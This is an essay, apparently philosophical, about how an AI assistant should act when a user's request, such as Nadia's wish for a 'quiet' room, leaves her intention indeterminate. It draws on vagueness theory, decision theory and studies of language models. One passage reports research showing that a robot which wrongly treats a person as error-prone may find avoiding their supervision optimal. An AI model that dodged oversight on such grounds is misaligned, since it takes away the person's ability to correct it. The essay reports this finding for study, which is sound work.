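"Det (N or P)" is true because N holds on S and P holds on F, so on each reading she wants one kind of quiet or the other. "Det N or Det P" is false because N fails on F and P fails on S, so neither N nor P is determinate.

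A rule can have the same structure. A club's rules may require that Ann or Ben chair each meeting without requiring either one in particular to do it. Similarly, it is determinate that Silent or Secluded is the best room for Nadia, since on each reading one of them scores 10 and Middling scores 7, but it isn't determinate which. It is also determinate that Middling is not the best, although it is the only room that is tolerable on both readings.

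Critics reply that "A or B" can only be true because A is true or because B is. Fine grants that this sounds very reasonable but thinks it confuses two senses of "true". Suppose John went to the river to fish. "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true whether "bank" means a riverside or a place for money. But neither half is true on both meanings, because John went to one kind of bank and not the other. The critics' principle holds for truth on a single meaning but fails for truth on all of them.

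A harder objection draws on Fine. "Casanova believes that he has had many mistresses" could be a vague report of a precise belief or a precise report of a vague belief. Fine thinks that "A or not A" is safe when vague words describe something precise, but not when the thing described is itself vague. If Nadia's intention is less specific than S or F, it may be vague in itself, and then it is doubtful that she wants one kind of quiet or the other. A supervaluationist can fall back on the weaker claim that every admissible way of *completing* her intention includes one kind or the other, which is enough for the assistant.

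### Could it be ordinary ignorance?

If the assistant accepts that N is indeterminate, how confident should it be that N is true? Epistemicists have the simplest answer. They hold that Nadia wanted one particular kind of quiet but that nobody can find out which.

Timothy Williamson's version of the view, as Williams presents it, starts from a long row of colour patches that begins with clear blues and gradually changes to other colours. There is a last blue patch, perhaps number 545. Someone who guesses 545 may be right, but the guess could too easily have been false to count as knowledge, because the boundary of "blue" depends on how the whole community uses the word, and a slight difference in remote usage would have moved it. An epistemicist about Nadia could say that some small influence, perhaps a brochure she glanced at last spring, settles the matter in favour of S. A guess that she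 wants little noise would then be correct, but only by luck.

If this is right, the second version of Nadia's story differs from the first only in leaving out the colleague. Williams points out that acting under indeterminacy would then not be a separate problem, since it is hard to see why this source of uncertainty should matter more than an unreliable witness or a poor memory. The assistant should then treat the two readings as equally likely, because it has no evidence for either, and book Middling for its expected value. But it should not spend time searching Nadia's old messages, because no evidence could reveal what she meant.

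The calculation assumes that the uncertainty is about facts, not values. Williams explains the difference with a choice between two options. The first is worth 1 if its outcome has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't, and the outcome is a borderline case. The second is worth 0.8. If the uncertainty is factual and we divide our confidence evenly, the first option is worth 0.5, and we should take the second. If the uncertainty is about what is valuable, the first option is worth 1 or 0, nobody can know which, and on Williams's view we can't average the two. Williams leans towards treating borderline cases as factual but knows of no compelling argument either way.

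If an assistant's job is to do what Nadia intends, its uncertainty looks factual, because her intention is a fact about her and the assistant knows how much each room would be worth in either case. The uncertainty is less clearly factual when the open question is how heavily noise should weigh against people in determining what is good for her. So the epistemicist's advice is firmer for her unfinished plan than for her unsettled values.

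One of several arguments against the reduction to ordinary ignorance comes from Ruth Chang's work on hard choices and uses an example of Miriam Schoenfield's. Somebody torn between giving to an arts charity and a homeless charity may give to either. If being torn were a matter of equal expected values, an extra penny for one charity would settle the choice, but it doesn't. Nadia could likewise stay torn between Silent and Secluded even if one of them came with a free breakfast. Williams takes this as a reason to reject the reduction for clashes of value, provided that ordinary uncertainty consists of single probabilities. The argument has less force for the assistant than for Nadia, because if those were the only two rooms, an assistant that took the one with breakfast would hardly have made a mistake.

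Williams's main worry concerns moral words. Williamson's explanation of vagueness requires that a vague word's boundary would move if people used the word slightly differently. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a Twin Earth where people apply the word "permissible" by different principles from ours but give it the same role in praise, blame and decisions. Most people judge that visitors from Earth would disagree with the inhabitants about what is permissible, rather than conclude that the word means something else there. If so, "permissible" keeps its meaning through large changes in use, and probably through small ones, and Williamson's explanation can't apply to it. This matters little in Nadia's case, since nobody thinks the meaning of "quiet" is so stable, but it matters more if we ask what the assistant is *permitted* to do with a borderline request.

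Keefe complains that epistemicists can't explain how our words get their exact boundaries. Weatherson answers that supervaluationists can't explain how words get their inexact ones either. Keefe also asks why, if there is a sharp line between the tall and the rest, nobody tries to find it. The hopelessness of the search doesn't explain this, since people do attempt the impossible, as Thomas Hobbes did when he tried to square the circle.

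I find the first complaint stronger for Nadia than Weatherson's answer allows.

 

The habits of millions of speakers might conceivably fix a line for "tall" at some arbitrary height. Nadia's request has only two candidate readings, and the facts about her are balanced between them. The facts about a real person are never perfectly balanced, so an epistemicist can always find some small difference, such as a brochure Nadia has forgotten. But it is hard to believe that the brochure could make it true that she was asking for little noise.

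Ordinary uncertainty doesn't require a hidden fact. Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron hold that it can be unsettled whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow, and that people should still be uncertain about it in the ordinary way. Williams thinks this is a more promising basis for the reduction than epistemicism, because it doesn't depend on shifting word boundaries. On this view, an assistant could use expected value while accepting that nothing settles which reading is correct. Like the comparison with the sodium-24 atom, the comparison with the trains is limited, because no later event will show what Nadia meant.

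### What the other theories imply about belief

The remaining theories keep the idea that nothing settles the matter but change something else. Williams (2014), in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, connects each theory to belief through the principle that our confidence in a claim should aim to match the confidence an all-knowing being would have in it. The theories give different answers because they assign different statuses to indeterminate claims.

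| Theory | Status of "Nadia wants little noise" | Confidence in it | Confidence in its denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | True or false, and nobody can find out which | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Truth-value gaps | Neither true nor false | 0 | 0 |
| Truth-value gluts | Both true and false | 1 | 1 |
| Degrees of truth | True to degree 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Classical supervaluationism | True or false, and indeterminate which | Indeterminate whether 1 or 0 | Indeterminate whether 0 or 1 |

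Derek Parfit favoured gaps for some moral questions, and Fine and Keefe accept them too, since by their definition a claim that is true on some readings and false on others is neither true nor false. Gaps conflict with a principle most people accept, that a claim is true if and only if things are as it says. Suppose neither N nor its denial, not-N, is true. By that principle, since N is not true, Nadia doesn't want little noise, and since not-N is not true, it isn't the case that she doesn't want little noise. These conclusions contradict each other, so a defender of gaps must give up the principle. The assistant would then have to say "it isn't true that she wants little noise" and refuse to conclude that she doesn't want it.

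Defenders of gluts, such as Graham Priest and Dominic Hyde, hold that borderline claims are both true and false. An assistant that followed them would sincerely assert both that Nadia wants little noise and that she doesn't. Fine suspects the dispute between gaps and gluts may be purely verbal, because what one side calls "true" the other can call "true and not false". The assistant would still have to choose a way of speaking to Nadia, and she would probably find either baffling.

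Degrees of truth look more useful, and supervaluationists can define them. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams takes the degree to which a claim is true to be the share of admissible readings on which it is true. With only S and F, N is true to degree 0.5. Now suppose again that any weight on noise from 0.2 to 0.8 is admissible, with Silent best above 0.7 and Secluded best below 0.3. If we count equal stretches of the range equally,

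Silent is best to degree 0.1/0.6 = 1/6; Secluded is best to degree 0.1/0.6 = 1/6; Middling is best to degree 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

These figures also show that the idea is too precise. Keefe's objection, in Weatherson's summary, is that if there is no fact about whether "Kylie is happy" is true, there is no fact about whether it is true to degree 0.314. Similarly, nothing about Nadia makes weights near 0.2 count exactly as much as weights near 0.5, and a different way of counting would give different shares. But shares of readings avoid Fine's problem with the blob. On the most common theory of degrees, a conjunction is as true as its less true half, so "Silent and Secluded each have the kind of quiet she wants" would be true to degree 0.5. No reading makes that sentence true, so its share of readings is 0.

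Classical supervaluationists, including Williams, keep the principle that a claim is true if and only if things are as it says. They hold that there is one correct reading, but that it is indeterminate which. A belief in N is accurate if N, so it is indeterminate whether the belief is accurate and whether the assistant ought to hold it. Cian Dorr and Michael Caie instead think the assistant ought to be in a state such that it is indeterminate what it believes, which is another difference of scope. If Williams is right, an assistant that simply believes N has not determinately gone wrong, whereas Dorr and Caie think it has.

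Philosophers often represent such a state by a set of probabilities instead of one (an imprecise credence), here 1 on reading S and 0 on reading F. Some indeterminate claims, however, have the same probability on every reading. Suppose a fair coin will choose between Silent and Secluded. The chance that it picks the room with the kind of quiet Nadia wants is 0.5 on both readings. The assistant can therefore be exactly half confident that the coin will pick the right kind, even though it will be indeterminate whether it did, however the coin lands.

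### A problem for half-confidence

An argument in Santorio and Williams's *Indeterminacy and Triviality* (2022) threatens every answer on which the assistant is half confident in N. It starts from the plausible principle that anyone certain of a claim should also be certain that it is determinately true. It would be strange to bet on N at any odds while suspecting that N is not determinately true. The proof then takes four steps.

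1. If the assistant learned N, it would be certain of N.
2. By the principle, it would then be certain of Det N.
3. If learning one claim would make us certain of a second, we must already be at least as confident in the second as in the first. So the assistant's present confidence in Det N is at least as high as its confidence in N.
4. The assistant knows that N is indeterminate, so its confidence in Det N is 0, and its confidence in N must be 0 as well.

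The same reasoning applies to P and to the denial of N, so the assistant must reject all of them outright, as a defender of gaps would. Santorio and Williams find this very implausible as a general result. People who think the future is open don't utterly reject the claim that they will catch this afternoon's train. But each way of blocking the proof has a drawback, and Santorio and Williams suspect that the usual theory of learning may need revision for claims about what is determinate.

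Two of the theories in the table suggest objections to the argument. An epistemicist can say that nobody could ever learn N, so there is no rational state of having learned it and the second step does not apply. A classical supervaluationist has a reason to reject the principle itself. On reading S, N is true and Det N is false, because F is also admissible. A perfectly accurate believer would then be certain of N and certain that N is not determinate, which the principle forbids.

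Keefe's logic has a related oddity. Keefe counts an argument as valid if its conclusion is true on all readings whenever its premises are, so "Det N" follows from "N". But the conditional "if N, then Det N" is false on reading S, whereas in classical logic "if A, then B" is a logical truth whenever B follows from A. Keefe replaces the classical rules with weaker ones, but Weatherson objects that these cannot prove even "if p, then p".

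The choice of theory can also change which room Nadia gets. Suppose that a room earns 10 points for having the kind of quiet she wants, and that Middling earns 7 in any case. Someone might instead write the rule as 10 points for having a kind of quiet that *it is true that* she wants. The two rules are classically equivalent, but Williams shows that rules like these are no longer equivalent once there are gaps, gluts or degrees. Under the second rule, Silent and Secluded each earn nothing if there are gaps, 10 if there are gluts, and 5 if N and P are true to degree 0.5. The assistant should then book Silent or Secluded if there are gluts, and Middling in the other two cases.

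The second instruction sounds attractive because it removes the indeterminacy from the decision, but it does so through a word that most people would never notice, and Nadia has no view about truth-value gaps. Williams adds that the method doesn't extend naturally to clashes between values, so it would not help if the relative weight of noise and people were unsettled.

### When it is unclear which readings are admissible

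So far the list of admissible readings has been exact, but the line between a reading that fits Nadia as well as its rivals and one that fits slightly worse is blurred. Suppose she once left a half-quiet hotel after one night and went home. This gives some support to a reading T, on which she would rather miss the conference than put up with a compromise, so that Middling is worth −6 and booking nothing −5. If T is admissible, it is indeterminate whether Middling is better than booking nothing. If T isn't admissible, Middling is determinately better. If T is a borderline case, it is indeterminate whether Middling is determinately better. Philosophers call this *higher-order vagueness*.

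Vagueness about which sentences are determinately true is awkward for supervaluationists, because their definition seems to leave no room for it. Any sentence is either true on all admissible readings or not, which draws a sharp line around the determinate truths. Keefe replies that "admissible" is itself vague, so we should apply the theory to it too and consider the various ways of making it precise. Weatherson objects that on every way of making "admissible" precise there is exactly one set of admissible readings, so by Keefe's own standard it is true that there is exactly one. He also objects that the theory concerns the readings that *are* admissible, not the ones that the word "admissible" applies to, so the vagueness of the word seems irrelevant.

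Fine builds the layers in explicitly. We choose a set of admissible readings, then a set of such sets to allow for borderline cases of admissibility, and so on. Either the layers stop somewhere, leaving a perfectly sharp line at the top, or the facts about what our language means are intrinsically vague. Fine admits that people's intuitions fail after the second or third layer. One way to get a firm notion of truth is to count a sentence as true only if it is true on every reading in every layer, so that "anything that smacks of being a borderline case" counts as a clear borderline case.

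An assistant this cautious would include T, and could no longer treat Middling as determinately better than no booking. Each added reading reduces what is determinate, so a very cautious list could leave the assistant with almost nothing to rely on. It can instead ask whether a doubtful reading would change the claim it is about to act on. T makes no difference to whether Nadia was asking about the conference nights or would be happy in the dormitory over the nightclub. The unclear boundary between admissible and inadmissible readings is a serious problem for a complete theory of truth, but it affects the assistant only when a doubtful reading calls for a different action from the clearly admissible ones.

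### Does alignment lose its target?

In discussions of AI alignment, people sometimes argue that there must be a fact about what a person wants overall, because there is clearly an alignment problem. If there were no such fact, they say, there would be no fact about whether an AI system was aligned with that person, and so no alignment problem.

Some questions about what she wants have no answer, but it does not follow, as the argument requires, that none of them do. It is indeterminate exactly where baldness begins, but some men are certainly bald. An assistant that booked nothing, emptied her savings to pay for the room, or lied to her about the booking would have acted contrary to both S and F, so it would determinately have failed her. For almost any request, the outcomes that worry alignment researchers most, such as AI systems seizing power or causing mass death, are contrary to every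 reading that anyone would seriously propose.

For less extreme acts, the answer depends on what "aligned" requires. If it requires the best available option, Middling determinately fails. If it requires an option worth at least 5 to her, Middling determinately passes. Under either standard, it is indeterminate whether Silent passes, and likewise Secluded. So there are facts about alignment under both standards, but people would have to choose between the standards even if every intention were definite.

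This reply needs a constraint, such as charity, to rule out perverse readings. If it were admissible that Nadia values the reverse of little noise, booking nothing would be worth 5 on that reading, more than any of the rooms, and an assistant that booked nothing would no longer have determinately failed her. With enough such readings, no act would be contrary to all of them, and alignment really would have no target.

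## Can an assistant tell a missing fact from missing information?

Readings S (little noise) and F (few people) are both admissible only if they fit all the facts about Nadia equally well, and her assistant will never have all the facts. It has her message, perhaps some old bookings, and sometimes the chance to ask her. It has to judge from these whether she settled on one kind of quiet without telling it or never settled on either. This matters because searching her messages for the kind she meant is worthwhile only if she had settled on one.

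The assistant could gather more evidence, rephrase its question to Nadia, or offer her a slightly better version of one room. The table shows the expected result of each test when the choice is between Silent and Secluded, including the case where she has compared the rooms and finds them exactly equal.

| Test | She settled on S | She finds the rooms equal | She never settled |
|---|---|---|---|
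| Gather more evidence | It increasingly favours S | It stays balanced | It stays balanced |
| Reword the question | Same answer each time | "Either" each time | Answer varies with the wording |
| Add breakfast to Silent | She wants Silent with or without it | She now wants Silent | She still has no preference |

### Evidence that converges

Evidence may stay balanced because it is the wrong kind. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a complete record of behaviour fits many accounts of what a person wants. The form of the questions can have the same effect. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), which compares ways of training language models on human preferences, reports a result by Qin and colleagues about groups whose members have different preferences. Comparing two options at a time can't reveal what types of people are in the group, so rankings of three or more options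 are necessary.

The same problem arises with one person who answers in two ways. Suppose Nadia ranks the rooms Silent, Middling, Secluded half the time, according to S, and in the reverse order the other half, according to F. If the assistant only asks about two rooms at a time, she picks each of them half the time, as someone choosing at random would. If it asks her to rank all three, she always puts Middling second, whereas a random chooser does so only a third of the time.

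Evidence that converges can mislead too. Suppose the assistant considers only S and F, and assumes that someone who has settled on a reading chooses accordingly 80% of the time. Nadia has settled on neither, but she happens to pick Silent in 6 choices out of 10. The evidence then favours S over F by a factor of

(0.8 / 0.2)^(6 − 4) = 16.

If she picks Silent 60 times out of 100, the factor is 4^20, or about a trillion, and the assistant is practically certain of an intention she doesn't have. It makes this mistake because it never considers the hypothesis that she picks each room half the time, which fits those 100 choices more than 4,000 times better than S does.

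### Asking in other words

Nadia's answers on the phone depend on whether the assistant mentions trains or a packed lobby. This suggests that she has not settled on a reading, but the survey experiments showed that a question's wording can also distort a view someone already holds.

A stable answer is not conclusive either. If the first question leads Nadia to decide on little noise, she will probably give the same answer to every later question, since intentions tend to persist. Her answers would then be as stable as if she had settled on S before she wrote. The test therefore works best on things she said before anyone asked.

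It helps to look at how the varying answers fit together. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models chose between pairs of items from a fixed set. Choices that look inconsistent when pooled may come from several coherent orderings, and a statistical model that allowed for more than one ordering recovered the two behind the pooled choices. Given the result of Qin and colleagues, the recovery presumably relies on assumptions about how the orderings produce choices. If Nadia's answers after a question about trains all fit S, and her answers after a question about lobbies all fit F, she probably has two definite ways of completing her plan. If her answers are scattered, she may be answering carelessly.

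### A slightly better room

If Nadia is still torn between Silent and Secluded when one of them comes with a free breakfast, the rooms are what Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Offering a small bonus like this is the usual way to detect incommensurability, and is called the *small-improvement test*.

Suppose the breakfast comes with Silent and is worth 1 to Nadia on either reading. Silent is now worth 11 on S and 1 on F, and Secluded is still worth 0 and 10. If Nadia has settled on a reading and the assistant thinks S and F equally likely, the expected values are

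Silent with breakfast: 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 1 = 6; Secluded: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.

If the assistant is merely uncertain what she intends, it should book Silent, because the rooms tied at 5 without breakfast and the breakfast breaks the tie. If her intention is indeterminate, Silent is better on S, but Secluded is still better on F, by 10 to 1. It remains indeterminate which room serves her better, and the breakfast would have to be worth more than 10 to make Silent better on both. If the indeterminacy is instead about how much weight noise gets relative to people, and every weight from 0.2 to 0.8 is admissible, a breakfast worth more than 6 would be enough.

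Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, contrasts conflicts of values with ties. Somebody who has chosen a charity and can pay by Visa or Mastercard should obviously use Visa if it adds 0.5% to the donation, but a bonus that small would not settle the choice for a donor torn between two charities. Williams holds that decisions under indeterminacy are like the torn donor's, even when no values conflict. In one example, Alpha can have a holiday now if Omega, the person who will walk out of the Cabinet, does hard manual labour later, and it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega. If they are the same person, this is a good bargain, and if not, Alpha is making somebody else work for Alpha's holiday. Readers have to judge for themselves whether improving the offer would settle the matter, but it is hard to see how a slightly longer holiday could.

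One limit of the test is that people may not notice small improvements. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a chooser who can't tell two options apart when their values differ by less than some threshold. If Nadia's threshold were 2, she could find the rooms equal and still express no preference after the offer of breakfast. The assistant can check for this by asking whether she prefers Silent with breakfast to Silent without it. If she does, she has noticed the breakfast, and her indecision about Secluded has another cause.

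The test has a more serious limit when the assistant can't ask Nadia and applies it to its own calculations. Suppose she has settled on a reading, but the assistant can only say that the probability of S is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.6, Silent with breakfast wins easily. At 0.4, it is worth 5 and Secluded is worth 6. The breakfast therefore doesn't break the tie, even though there is a fact about what she wants. An assistant with a single probability will find that the breakfast breaks the tie, and one with a range of probabilities may find that it doesn't, so the result depends on how the assistant represents its uncertainty, whatever is true of Nadia.

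### Living with the doubt

It will often be unclear whether a person has no settled intention or has one the assistant doesn't know. Most requests come once, in a sentence or two, so there are no repeated answers to compare. Asking may create the intention that the assistant is trying to discover. Nadia's report may not help much, because people easily confuse having no settled view with having one they haven't consulted. Some people will be between the two cases, with a slight leaning that may or may not count as a settled intention.

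The assistant can still give a probability to the claim that she never settled. Call it *u*, and divide the remaining probability evenly between "she settled on S" and "she settled on F". If she never settled, Silent is worth 10 on reading S and 0 on reading F. Overall, then,

Silent is worth 5(1 − *u*) + 10*u* = 5 + 5*u* under reading S and 5(1 − *u*) = 5 − 5*u* under reading F.

Middling is worth 7 in every case. Silent and Secluded can each beat it only if 5 + 5*u* is more than 7, which requires *u* to be above 0.4. So if the assistant is more than 60% confident that Nadia settled on something, Middling has the highest expected value on both readings, and the assistant can book it without resolving the doubt. It needs a view about how to act on an indeterminate intention only if it thinks indeterminacy is fairly likely.

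### How training hides the difference

Developers commonly train language models by showing people two answers and asking which they prefer. A *reward model* then learns to give every answer a score that predicts these choices, and the developers use the scores to train the language model. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If *r*(A) is the score of option A, then

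P(a person chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Suppose a developer makes Nadia choose between Silent and Secluded many times, and she picks each half the time because she has settled on neither kind of quiet. The formula gives 0.5 only if the two scores are equal, so the reward model treats the rooms as equally good. It would also do this if she were indifferent, or if half the people in a crowd had settled on S and the other half on F. Any breakfast that raises Silent's score then makes the model rank Silent higher. A system trained on this score will treat an indeterminate preference as a tie, and the small-improvement test can't recover the difference because the system has only one number for each room.

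Benavoli and colleagues show that forced choices also make a rational person look irrational. They imagine a person who has two *utility functions*, which assign a value to each option as S and F do, but no fixed trade-off between them. Each time the person has to choose, they combine the two functions using a weight on the first that varies a little between occasions. Suppose Nadia's weight on noise averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. She prefers Silent with breakfast to Secluded whenever the weight is above 0.45, which is about 69% of the time. A learner that assumes a single utility function would infer that she thinks Silent with breakfast is slightly better and makes a mistake in 31% of her choices.

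However, her apparent mistakes have a pattern. Every weight favours Silent with breakfast over Silent without, so she never gets that choice wrong. In this model, her choices vary more when the two utility functions disagree more about a pair of options. A learner that assumes uniform noise will miss this pattern, but one that tests whether errors are concentrated on conflicts could use it as evidence that she has more than one standard.

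Mistaking a person's incomplete preferences for errors can affect whether an AI system accepts their supervision. In the game that Benavoli and colleagues analyse, a robot learns what a person wants from their choices and can then act, do nothing, or defer to the person. They prove that if the person looks error-prone and the robot is certain what the person wants, deferring is never its best option. A developer who forces a rational person to choose between incomparable options can make that person look error-prone, which gives the robot a false reason to avoid their supervision. If the person may decline to choose, a robot that models incomplete preferences never finds deferring worse than its alternatives. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot must allow for incomplete preferences.

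The threat to supervision depends on a rather extreme learner, because a robot that is uncertain about the person's utilities may defer even if the person looks error-prone, depending on the numbers. The proof also assumes that the weights vary randomly. Benavoli and colleagues say that other mechanisms have similar effects, but someone who always breaks a deadlock in the same way, perhaps by taking the cheaper room, would make consistent choices, and the learner would infer a firm preference from what is only a habit.

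Letting people keep both options solves part of the problem. In one example, Benavoli and colleagues simulate a person with two utility functions who keeps both options whenever the functions disagree, and the learner recovers good approximations of both functions from 100 such choices. But "both" can mean several things. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of language models' own preferences, added the answers "Equal" and "Depends" to a forced choice between two actions and treated the frequency of these answers as an indicator of indeterminacy. Neither answer by itself shows that the preference is indeterminate, because "Equal" suggests a tie and "Depends" may just mean that the model needs more information.

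### Can an optimiser recognise a hard choice?

Wang argues that the problem lies in how AI agents optimise for several objectives, and not just in their training data. There are two basic ways to do this. In *scalarised* optimisation, the system gives each objective a weight and adds up the results, so that every option has a single score. One score is always higher than, lower than or equal to another, so two options can't be incommensurable. In *Pareto* optimisation, the system rejects any option that another option beats on at least one objective and matches on the rest, and keeps whatever is left.

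Pareto optimisation would keep all three of Nadia's rooms. But it would also keep them all if Nadia cared far more about noise than people and had an obvious favourite, or if she found the rooms exactly equal. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Pareto optimisation keeps both options because each is better than the other in some respect, yet nobody finds the choice hard. Measuring how evenly an agent's probabilities are spread over its options doesn't help either, since an even spread may come from ignorance or from equality.

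Wang thinks training on human choices is an unreliable remedy. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and then reasoned their way to a preference. The record of the choice is the same in each case. Researchers could add "incommensurable" to the list of possible answers, but most people don't have the concept, and a small panel of experts who do would not represent the public.

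Wang proposes an *ensemble*, a set of reward models that give the objectives slightly different weights. The proposal builds on a theory by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz in which two options are incommensurable if it is permissible to prefer either of them. The agent prefers an option if every model ranks it first, is indifferent if every model scores the options equally, and treats the choice as hard if the models' rankings differ. Three models would score Nadia's rooms as follows.

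| Weight on little noise | Silent | Silent with breakfast | Secluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 9 | 2 |

The ensemble's three models disagree about whether Silent or Secluded is better, and they still disagree when Silent includes breakfast, as the small-improvement test requires. All three rank Silent with breakfast above Silent without it, so the test separates this easy choice from the hard one between Silent and Secluded.

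The proposal's weak point is the source of its weights. Engineers already use ensembles to measure ignorance, because models trained on limited data tend to disagree where the data are sparse. An ensemble for the version in which Nadia told her colleague could look just like the one in the table. Wang distinguishes the proposal from *robust optimisation*, a method for making decisions that remain good when the weights are unknown, on the grounds that robust optimisation assumes that a correct set of weights exists and the ensemble doesn't. But that difference lies in what the designers believe about the weights, and an assistant couldn't detect it from the ensemble's output. The assistant can learn from an ensemble that the readings disagree, but it needs other grounds for thinking that no fact decides between them.

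It is also doubtful that optimisation itself is the obstacle. Each model in the ensemble is an ordinary optimiser, and the agent can recognise a hard choice because it has several scores for each option. Wang accepts that the argument does not directly apply to language models, which can describe a choice as hard, but thinks they are then predicting what people would say, which is quite different from finding the choice hard. A good prediction might be enough for Nadia's assistant, because it needs to recognise that *her* preferences are unsettled and doesn't have to find the choice hard itself. The remaining question is how reliably language models recognise unsettled preferences.

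Wang also concedes that nobody demanded this ability from older software, and that a car that stopped to consult its driver about every hard choice would be dangerous. An ensemble would probably be slower and more expensive. These concessions matter less when an assistant has a few minutes to book a room.

### What language models do

Earlier models seldom expressed indecision. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro descriptions of two patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. Across 14 such cases, about 17% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the choices of the eight models. When offered options such as flipping a coin, the models rarely chose them. Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models express more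 indecision, but they still did not fully match the human pattern. Some of the variation among people comes from disagreement between those who had made up their minds, so it doesn't measure how many were undecided.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) reports the most detailed test. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b were given lists of people's preferences and asked questions that the lists either settled or left open. Each model answered each type of question 30 times. When the lists left a question open, a response counted as correct only if the model pointed this out.

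In one type of question, models had to say which of two bundles a person would prefer, given a ranking of the single items. Suppose Nadia ranks silence first, then a gym, then breakfast, then a pool. The ranking doesn't settle whether she would take a hotel with silence and a pool over one with a gym and breakfast, because the first has both her favourite feature and her least favourite. With 50 items ranked without ties, no model recognised that the preference was unsettled in more than 17% of its answers. The models nearly always chose the bundle with the top-ranked item, even when it held only that item and the other held more than 20. They seldom said that this was an assumption. They could compare bundles, since they nearly always answered correctly when one was clearly better.

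Rewriting the lists as sentences about somebody's favourite meals made no real difference. Giving the models examples, or telling them not to make assumptions, didn't reliably help either. When the models could write programs to find the answer, they built the same assumption into the program. They did better when something was visibly missing, such as when the question concerned an item that wasn't on the list. GPT-5.2 recognised that problem in 42% to 50% of its answers in the test with rewritten lists.

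Offering the answer "there is not enough information to decide" had a mixed effect. On one set of questions, the models saw 150 comparisons between pairs of items and had to work out whether these implied a preference between two others. When the comparisons implied none, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never identified this without the extra answer and always did with it. But when a chain of nine comparisons did imply a preference, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33% with the extra answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on the questions with no implied preference without getting worse on the others. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, at least, the option seems to have made it more cautious but no better at telling the cases apart.

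Hosseini and colleagues mostly use "undetermined" to mean that the information given doesn't entail an answer. A longer list might have settled the question, so these cases are more like the version of Nadia's story in which the colleague knows. One task is closer to the other version. The models saw a complete ranking with ties and had to say whether an item was among a person's top choices when the cut-off fell inside a tie. If the fourth, fifth and sixth items are tied, no further fact about the ranking settles whether any particular one of them is in the top five. GPT-5.2 answered "uncertain" 63% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. The models' answers also depended on how they were asked, as Nadia's did on the telephone. When the researchers first asked for the list of top choices and then allowed only yes or no, all four models said yes in at least 90% of cases.

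Newer models still fill gaps in their instructions by default, but they can avoid it when they have a clear rule. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), Pan, Xia and colleagues asked models to pick the better of two responses using criteria that didn't specify how to weigh them against each other. They count a verdict as justified only if every admissible weighting favours the same response. This is the definition of "determinately" with weightings in place of readings. GPT-6.1-sol saw 200 pairs, each in both orders, in which each response was better on some criterion. It named a winner in 176 of the 400 trials, and in 119 of those it didn't mention the extra assumption it needed.

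Pan and colleagues then added a rule that a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. With this rule, GPT-6.1-sol named no winner in any of the 400 conflicts and answered all 400 control questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse with the "not enough information" option, but the answer format also changed when the rule was added, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

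The same study shows why a stable answer is weak evidence of a fact. Six smaller open-weight models, with their reasoning modes off where they had them, received the exact scores and an instruction not to count criteria. They still named winners in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. Some of these choices depended on which response came first. But in 577 cases a model chose the same response in both orders, and it was always the one that won on more criteria. An assistant with a default rule like counting criteria would consistently book the same room for Nadia, however the options were presented, and its consistency would come only from that rule.

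A clear rule doesn't help if the assistant doesn't notice the conflict. Pan and colleagues also used real conversations in which four human raters agreed that each response was better in some way. Even with the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid trials. Each time, it applied the rule correctly to its own assessment of the responses, but that assessment left out the advantage the raters saw in the losing response. An assistant that takes "quiet" to mean only little noise would make the same mistake with Nadia's message, because it would see nothing to be unsure about.

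## What do the main decision rules recommend?

Suppose the assistant knows that readings S (little noise) and F (few people) are both admissible, and is sure that Nadia never settled on either. It still has to book one of the rooms or none. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for turning two columns of numbers like hers into a choice. Most of these theorists were thinking of people whose beliefs don't fit a single probability.

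### Sets of probabilities and sets of values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses the example of whether the Earth will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. It is hard to see what would make a probability of 0.75 right and 0.7497 wrong. An imprecise credence replaces the single number with a set of probability functions. James Joyce, a philosopher who defends the idea, compares the set to a committee. Each member has exact opinions and revises them in the usual way on new evidence, and the committee as a whole represents what the person believes. If some members give the warming a probability of 0.2 and others 0.8, the person has no view about whether it is more likely than heads on a fair coin.

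The idea can explain choices that a single probability can't. In a well-known problem from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense only if black is less likely than red, and the second only if black is more likely than red. But if the committee's probabilities for black run from 0 to 2/3, a bet on black is worth anywhere from $0 to $67, against $33 for red, and neither bet is better on every member's view. The same holds for the second pair, so both choices are reasonable. (Some experiments suggest that the pattern is less common than its fame implies.)

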